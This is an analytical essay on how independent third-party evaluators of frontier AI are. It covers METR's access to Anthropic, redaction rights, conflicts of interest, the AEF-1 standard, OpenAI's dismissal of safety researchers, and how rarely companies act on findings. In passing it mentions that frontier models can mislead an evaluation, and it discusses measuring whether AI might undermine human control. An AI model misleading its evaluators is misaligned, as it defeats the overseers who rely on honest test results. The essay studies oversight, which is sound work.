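Whoever picks the tasks can favour a system without altering the scores, so an outsider who runs a developer's test is independent only in conducting the evaluation, not in developing it. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that the companies that create AI also play a key role in designing and marketing evaluations. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, add that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes blurred.

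FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build, had both problems. Epoch made the funding public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3's score. The following month, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch had been restricted from disclosing the partnership and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributing mathematicians. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch kept back a set that OpenAI hadn't seen.

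A developer that can read the questions can tune a system to them without training on them. An evaluator can expose this by reporting a separate score for a held-out set. OpenAI's money doesn't seem to have biased Epoch's measurement in this case, since Epoch published a score for the released o3 that was less than half of what OpenAI had announced for the preview. The harm came from keeping the arrangement secret, which prevented contributors from deciding whether they wanted to work on OpenAI's terms.

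Developers usually choose the evaluator too. Suppose five honest evaluators would give the same agent slightly different scores, with a standard deviation of 5 points, because they use different tasks and standards. If the developer can tell from their earlier work who is most generous and always picks them, the published score will be about 5.8 points above the average of the five. This is the same selection effect as choosing the best of several agent variants, and it occurs even if none of the evaluators is biased. One evaluator can't prevent this alone, but a fund or regulator that assigns evaluators could.

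### What access the developer gives and can withdraw

An outside evaluator's access determines which claims it can check. Developers usually grant this access voluntarily, so an evaluator that wants it again may soften its report. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

METR's record with Anthropic is some evidence against this worry. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to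 be very informative, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for a much deeper assessment, so METR evidently didn't lose access because of its criticism. This one case can't show that other evaluators feel equally free to criticize.

Access has since grown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices under an arrangement announced on 15 October. They work on company hardware and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's Japanese report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

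When evaluators work on a developer's hardware, the developer could in principle see which files they open and which tests they are preparing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on outside access has mostly focused on protecting the developer's secrets and has neglected the evaluator's. If a developer can see the tests beforehand, readers can't fully trust the results or the evaluator's independence.

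The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful warning. Evaluators working inside a company give the public no evidence until they publish findings that others can examine. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about working as an evaluator.

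### Who can edit or block the report

A developer that can block evaluators' reports can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose ten evaluators study an agent, and six find it sound while four find it faulty. If the developer blocks two of the unfavourable reports, readers will see six favourable reports out of eight, or 75% instead of 60%.

The terms METR works under have varied considerably within a single year. Four companies let METR test internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's account, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic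 could have vetoed their review. They had written it under older terms and expected later work to have different ones. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| METR's work in 2026 | Anthropic's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Approve disclosure of non-public evidence | No redaction mattered to the conclusions, except where the report says so |
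| Summary on Mythos 5.1 (September) | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment review (October) | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
| Acceleration assessment (November) | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's main safeguard is the right to tell readers when a company has redacted something and whether a finding depends on the redacted material. This stops a company from removing evidence secretly, but readers still have to take METR's word for what the evidence showed. METR also doesn't always judge whether the secrecy is justified. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence and said it had not reviewed whether leaving that evidence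 out was appropriate.

Another safeguard is to publish a review of each draft, so that readers can see what the evaluator thought before the company responded. In an early case, both Anthropic's risk report and METR's review went through several revisions (METR, 2025). For a later report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of the version it received on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences between the reviews.

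### Personal ties

METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but thinks METR understates the problem. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

Friendship with a company's staff could make an evaluator more lenient, or quicker to accept the company's explanation of an odd result. METR discloses conflicts that it can't remove, which alerts readers to them but leaves them in place. A strict rule against such conflicts would exclude many of the best-qualified evaluators when most people who understand frontier models have worked with one another.

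### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November 2026 acceleration assessment is the best-documented test so far of what an outsider can do with deep access. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing the research.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's project ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or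 its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

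That interval covers the uncertainty within one method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

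METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but described that judgement as substantially uncertain. The finding also may not carry over to messier work. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that a program or a model can grade most of the measured tasks.

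An outsider with only public access might well have reached a different conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the released models alone are consistent with one jump and otherwise steady progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at METR, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR's finding merely reflected its expectations.

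The redactions are harder to assess. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The reason is plausible, since an evaluator worried about the pace of AI wouldn't want to publish information that would increase it. But only METR and Anthropic can tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. METR did publish a table listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

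Expert judgement also matters more here than in a benchmark score. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed to some extent. Other specialists can't see this evidence, though they might have interpreted it differently.

### Anthropic's figure and METR's

Anthropic had already said publicly, in its Risk Report of August 2026, that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that the comparison was with the speed of the work without AI.

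The private version of the same report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But the private version also described it as plausible that the company's overall acceleration exceeded a factor of two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Chan and Huamani quote METR's overall view that the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

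The public sentence may still have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR's later estimate also measures something slightly different, which is how fast the models improved for any reason. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.8 times, which is also below two. But METR's baseline is a period when Anthropic's staff already used AI, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure. The public version left out how close the estimate was to two, and a reader could reasonably have imagined 1.3.

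In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This difference bears on a commitment that Anthropic made.

A high benchmark score helps a developer sell a product, but a low figure is more reassuring in a risk report. The company's incentives were mixed because it was also preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to hear about fast progress. An outside evaluator has to work out whether a high or low figure would suit the developer in the document under review.

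### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations in its standard AEF-1. Under the standard, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. One item on its checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

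In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes the standard as long, at about 19 pages, and "full of loopholes". Its question about employment covers only jobs held during the evaluation, so it misses people who have recently left the developer, finished a consulting contract or received a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

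One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's assessment of Anthropic. A member of the team was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Readers learned of the talks only because METR disclosed more than the checklist required. In another case, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention his earlier job.

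These examples show ties but give no evidence that any of them changed a result. The objection is still sound, and the gap would be easy to close. A 48-month disclosure rule excludes nobody, so a small field could adopt it without losing the experts it needs. But someone negotiating a job with the company under evaluation should probably not be on the team.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives and friends, lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't address an evaluator's hope of future access. METR's published rule on donations, for instance, covers AI companies' employees but doesn't mention their investors. Future access is the hardest of these problems to fix with a form, because an evaluator can fear losing it even if the developer never mentions the possibility.

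People involved in the forum had answered an earlier post by referring Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The standard at least requires evaluators to answer the same questions in public, which allowed Bak-Coleman to find the gaps.

### Embedded assessors and three dismissals at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that he too supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. In November the company announced its first embedded assessments. One of the assessors was Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the arrangement. A rival's money could make an assessor too harsh, or at least make OpenAI more cautious about what it shares. American cardiology associations let a panel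 member with such a tie join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendation.

Embedded assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and that the company had said the problem was how it was done.

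Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. A company may legitimately punish a leak, even one to an evaluator it works with. But the three wrote that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and that could happen whichever account is right. METR's assessment at Anthropic drew on about fifteen interviews. If employees are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, they will say less, and readers of the final report won't be able to tell what is missing. Written rules that name the evaluators and the topics staff may discuss with them would remove much of the doubt.

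### Who should choose the evaluators

Companies have a serious argument for choosing their own evaluators. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives trusted evaluators deep access and lets them report their evidence and conclusions. Few organisations know how frontier models can mislead an evaluation, and a voluntary arrangement can begin without waiting for legislation. The November assessment supports this case, since an evaluator Anthropic had invited criticised the company's public wording.

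Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank supervisor has a legal right of access that the bank can't end after a bad report, and voluntary evaluators lack that protection. Gyges considers METR too small, too close to the company and too dependent on its permission to act as such a supervisor. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs and finance, and concludes that formal mechanisms for access and follow-up would help.

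A legal right of access might also help with redactions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. If legislators kept the report confidential, they could read the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anybody could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. An auditor of company accounts applies rules that others can look up. Without such rules, the public has to trust an evaluator's private judgement, which is a poor basis for developing standards. The argument applies to METR's assessment six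 weeks later, since most of its best evidence was secret.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An independent evaluation may not lead a company to change anything. Belfer Center researchers looked for public evidence of companies' responses to 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were unfavourable findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

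The researchers found no specific and proportionate response to 154 of those 179 findings (86%). They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and attributed it to the finding. Governments did little more. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings and binding action in one case.

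The 86% is the share of cases with no documented response, so it probably overstates inaction. A company counts as unresponsive if it fixes a fault quietly or without crediting the outsider. The definition also excludes some responses. After METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version, but that revision wouldn't count because rewording a report doesn't add a safeguard to a model.

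Companies could make the real rate much easier to measure by publishing a short reply to each significant finding, stating what they had changed or why they had changed nothing. The evaluator could then test the system again and report whether any fix worked.
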